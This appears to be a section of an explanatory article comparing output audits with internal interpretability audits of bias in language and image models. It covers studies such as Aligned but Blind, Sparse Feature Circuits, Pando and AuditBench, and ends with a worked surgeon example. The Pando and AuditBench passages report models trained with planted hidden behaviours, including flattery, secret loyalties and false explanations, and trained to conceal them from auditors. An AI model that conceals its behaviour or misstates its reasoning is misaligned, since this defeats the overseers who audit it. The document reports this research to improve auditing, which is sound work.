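Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, studied a case where direct questions gave a misleadingly good result. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In indirect prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

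Alignment cut the share of biased answers to direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect prompts, where a model with no preference would score 50%, it raised the share from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers replaced the two colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored only 38.5%. The model seems to have avoided the stereotype when the prompt was clearly about race.

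To find out how the model represented the ambiguous words, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activity for "black" and "white" from the indirect prompts into a question that asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour. Their score compares how much this changed the probability of each answer:

race-blind score = change in p(colour) − change in p(race)

The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). With names, it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The unaligned model scored −0.022, meaning it represented colour and race about equally.

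Sun and colleagues then replaced the aligned model's activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as races reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. This second result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the examples also taught the model to discuss unequal treatment.

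The indirect test reveals bias that remains after alignment, and the intervention helps explain it. An auditor who asked only direct questions might miss this bias and conclude that alignment had solved the problem. An auditor who looked only for a representation of race might make the same mistake, because they would find less of it after alignment.

The explanation has gaps, though. The unbiased direct answers came from the 70B model, while the patching scores and interventions came from the 8B model, which gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions even after alignment. Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race activates the model's safety training, but they didn't trace that link. Some of the pairings may also come from other meanings of "black", as in Bai and colleagues' word test. Sun and colleagues count these pairings as biased because a reader could plausibly take them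 to be about race.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what both audits should find. Marks and colleagues planted one in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using biographies of professors and nurses. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every training biography correctly from gender alone. They trained a classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

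They then used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, they judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. The table shows results on the balanced test set, where the classifier's answers would match gender about 50% of the time if it ignored gender.

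| Classifier | Profession correct | Worst group correct | Answers that match gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

Both audits found the shortcut. The output audit needed biographies of female professors and male nurses, because the original classifier would have looked very accurate on biographies like those in its training set. The internal audit needed no such examples, which would be an advantage where examples that go against a correlation are hard to find. But the researchers had planted the gender signal and also judged the features, so the experiment doesn't show that someone unaware of the signal would have noticed it.

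The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing ten features from the model's first stage gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training worked better, giving 93.7% and 89.2%. A word search could therefore have removed the shortcut the autoencoder found, though gender in a picture has no equivalent set of words to delete.

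### Tests with other planted answers

Nobody seems to have planted a shortcut in a generator's training data and then measured how well output audits and internal audits each discover it. Park and colleagues used prompts and interventions on models with a planted gap, but they already knew which attributes to look for. The closest tests use language models with planted rules or behaviours.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others, with or without results from a tool that examines the model's internals.

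The researchers also varied whether the models explained their rules truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the models for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Much of what the autoencoders detected seemed to reflect which facts the prompt contained, whether or not the model used those facts.

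Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here, I is the information the tool gives about the model's next answer beyond what the outputs, the explanation and the new prompt already give. If I is zero, the tool can't help even a perfect auditor. If I is 0.02 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, the tool can raise the auditor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

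In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted broader behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit them. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that wrote many text openings for the model to continue. Internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but sparse autoencoders again helped little.

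These results favour output audits, but part of the difference comes from how well the investigator used its tools. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, yet the investigator ignored it, couldn't distinguish it from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. None of these tests involved images, and an unfamiliar pattern in an image may be harder to put into words.

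### Four possible results

Running both an output audit and an internal audit on one suspected tie can give any of four results. In the table, an internal audit "finds" a tie if a probe, a feature's activity or an intervention suggests one.

| Result | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a tie | The model has learned the association and uses it | Change the feature on new prompts and check what else changes |
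| Neither finds one | There is no tie, or both tests missed it | Run the audit on a model with a known tie, then widen the prompts and the layers |
| Only the output audit does | The sampler, added software or labels create the pattern, or the internal audit missed the feature | Run the bare model with fixed settings, check labels by eye, then search other layers |
| Only the internal audit does | The model holds the information without using it, or the prompts don't bring the tie out | Intervene, then try indirect prompts and unusual combinations |

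When an output audit and an internal audit both find an association, they may have found different ones. Finding a feature for men inside a model and many men in its pictures doesn't establish that the word "surgeon" connects the two. DiffLens did not establish that connection.

An output audit alone can be enough to show that a product is faulty. If a company's software adds a koala to every picture of an Australian politician, users get the wrong result even though the image model hasn't learned to associate the two. An internal audit then helps show that the software needs fixing.

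A result from internals alone needs more caution. Hu and colleagues found that, in two of the models, the neurons they had linked to Asian and Native American people were less selective for text about those groups than the Latino neurons were for text about Latino people. Neither a successful probe nor a neuron's label shows that the model will treat anyone differently. Auditors always measure an intervention's effect by counting outputs, so if they find an effect that the first output audit missed, they should look for ordinary prompts that produce the same effect.

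### Access, cost and evidence

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compares internal and output methods for auditing language models. Internal methods give finer detail, but outsiders can't apply them to most large commercial models. Output methods work on nearly any model, but researchers usually design each one for a particular bias and setting. Much the same is true of image generators.

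| | Output audit | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs | Weights or internal activity |
| Cost | Rises with the number of prompts, samples and labels | High at first, for training an autoencoder and interpreting its features; interventions also need new samples |
| Unforeseen attributes | Can find them if they appear in the samples and the detector recognises them | Can find them without labels if the autoencoder has learned them and someone recognises the feature |
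| Causal evidence | Shows which words change the output, but not how | Strong from a careful intervention, weak from a probe or activity alone |
| False alarms | Wrong labels, a poor reference, or effects of surrounding software | Information that the model doesn't use, or damage from large changes |

Output audits and internal audits can require very different amounts of computing power and human time. Rahman and colleagues measured five seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so an auditor can generate 1,000 pictures in about 83 minutes at that rate. Training an autoencoder for an internal audit takes far more computing power, although other auditors of the same model can reuse it. Interpreting its features takes human time for each new question.

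In most audits, it makes sense to start with outputs and examine the model's internals only when the cause matters. The main exception is when the auditor can't produce or recognise the cases that would expose the shortcut, as with a profession classifier tested only on male professors and female nurses.

### A combined audit of "surgeon"

The invented model B from earlier shows how the two methods can work together. It draws men for 97% of "a surgeon" prompts and women for only 60% of "a female surgeon" prompts. Suppose an auditor has the model's weights and wants to know whether the word "surgeon" causes both results.

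The auditor first records the reference, tolerance, settings and labelling rules, then generates 500 pictures for each prompt. The prompt "A person" produces 52% men, so a general preference for men doesn't fully explain the default for surgeons. The default fails if the reference is the invented workforce, in which 70% of surgeons are men, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points.

The next step is to test the unusual combination. "A female surgeon" produces men in 200 of 500 pictures, or 40%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. "A female teacher" produces men in only 2%, and nearly all the pictures for "a male surgeon" show a surgeon, so the model can apply "female" to another occupation and can draw surgeons. These checks matter because an internal explanation of a failure means little if the model can't do the basic task. For the same reason, Shan and Mueller concentrated on the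 larger of two Gemma models, since the smaller one matched the expected race for only 61.8% of names.

To locate the feature, the auditor runs "a female surgeon" and "a female teacher" from the same starting noise and records how active each feature is at each step. Suppose five features respond to men in many kinds of picture, strongly influence the gender of the person drawn, and are more active for the surgeon from the earliest steps. These five are candidates for the link between surgeons and men. The auditor tests them on new starting noise, because features chosen on one set of pictures may fit that set by chance.

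The auditor replaces the five features' activity in the surgeon run with their activity in the matching teacher run. Both prompts contain the word "female", so the change removes what "surgeon" added to these features. The auditor also makes the opposite change and, as a control, alters five unrelated features by the same amount.

| Prompt | Change to the features | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
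| "a female surgeon" | None | 40% |
| "a female surgeon" | Five features set to their teacher levels | 9% |
| "a female surgeon" | Five unrelated features changed equally | 39% |
| "a female teacher" | None | 2% |
| "a female teacher" | Five features set to their surgeon levels | 31% |
| "a surgeon" | None | 97% |
| "a surgeon" | Five features set to their "person" levels | 64% |

Changing the features removes 31 points of the 38-percentage-point gap between the female surgeon and the female teacher. Adding the surgeon's activity to the teacher run also produces men, so the first change probably did not work just by disturbing the model. For the plain prompt, the same features account for 33 of the 45 points between "a surgeon" and "a person". The default and the binding therefore seem to share much of their cause, though each also has other causes.

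The auditor then samples again with prompts not used in the search, such as "a woman performing surgery", and at a second guidance scale. Someone who doesn't know which pictures came from the changed model labels them and checks that the surgical clothes, the setting and the picture quality are still intact. If the pictures no longer show men but no longer show surgeons either, the features carried more than gender, and the result is weak evidence about the link. Even with a clean result, this procedure only tests the cause. After a permanent repair, the model would also still have to produce a male surgeon when prompted for one.

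If the share of men had stayed near 40% whatever the auditor changed, the binding would still belong in the report, with its internal cause listed as unknown, because the 200 pictures of men would still be wrong outputs for the prompt "a female surgeon".
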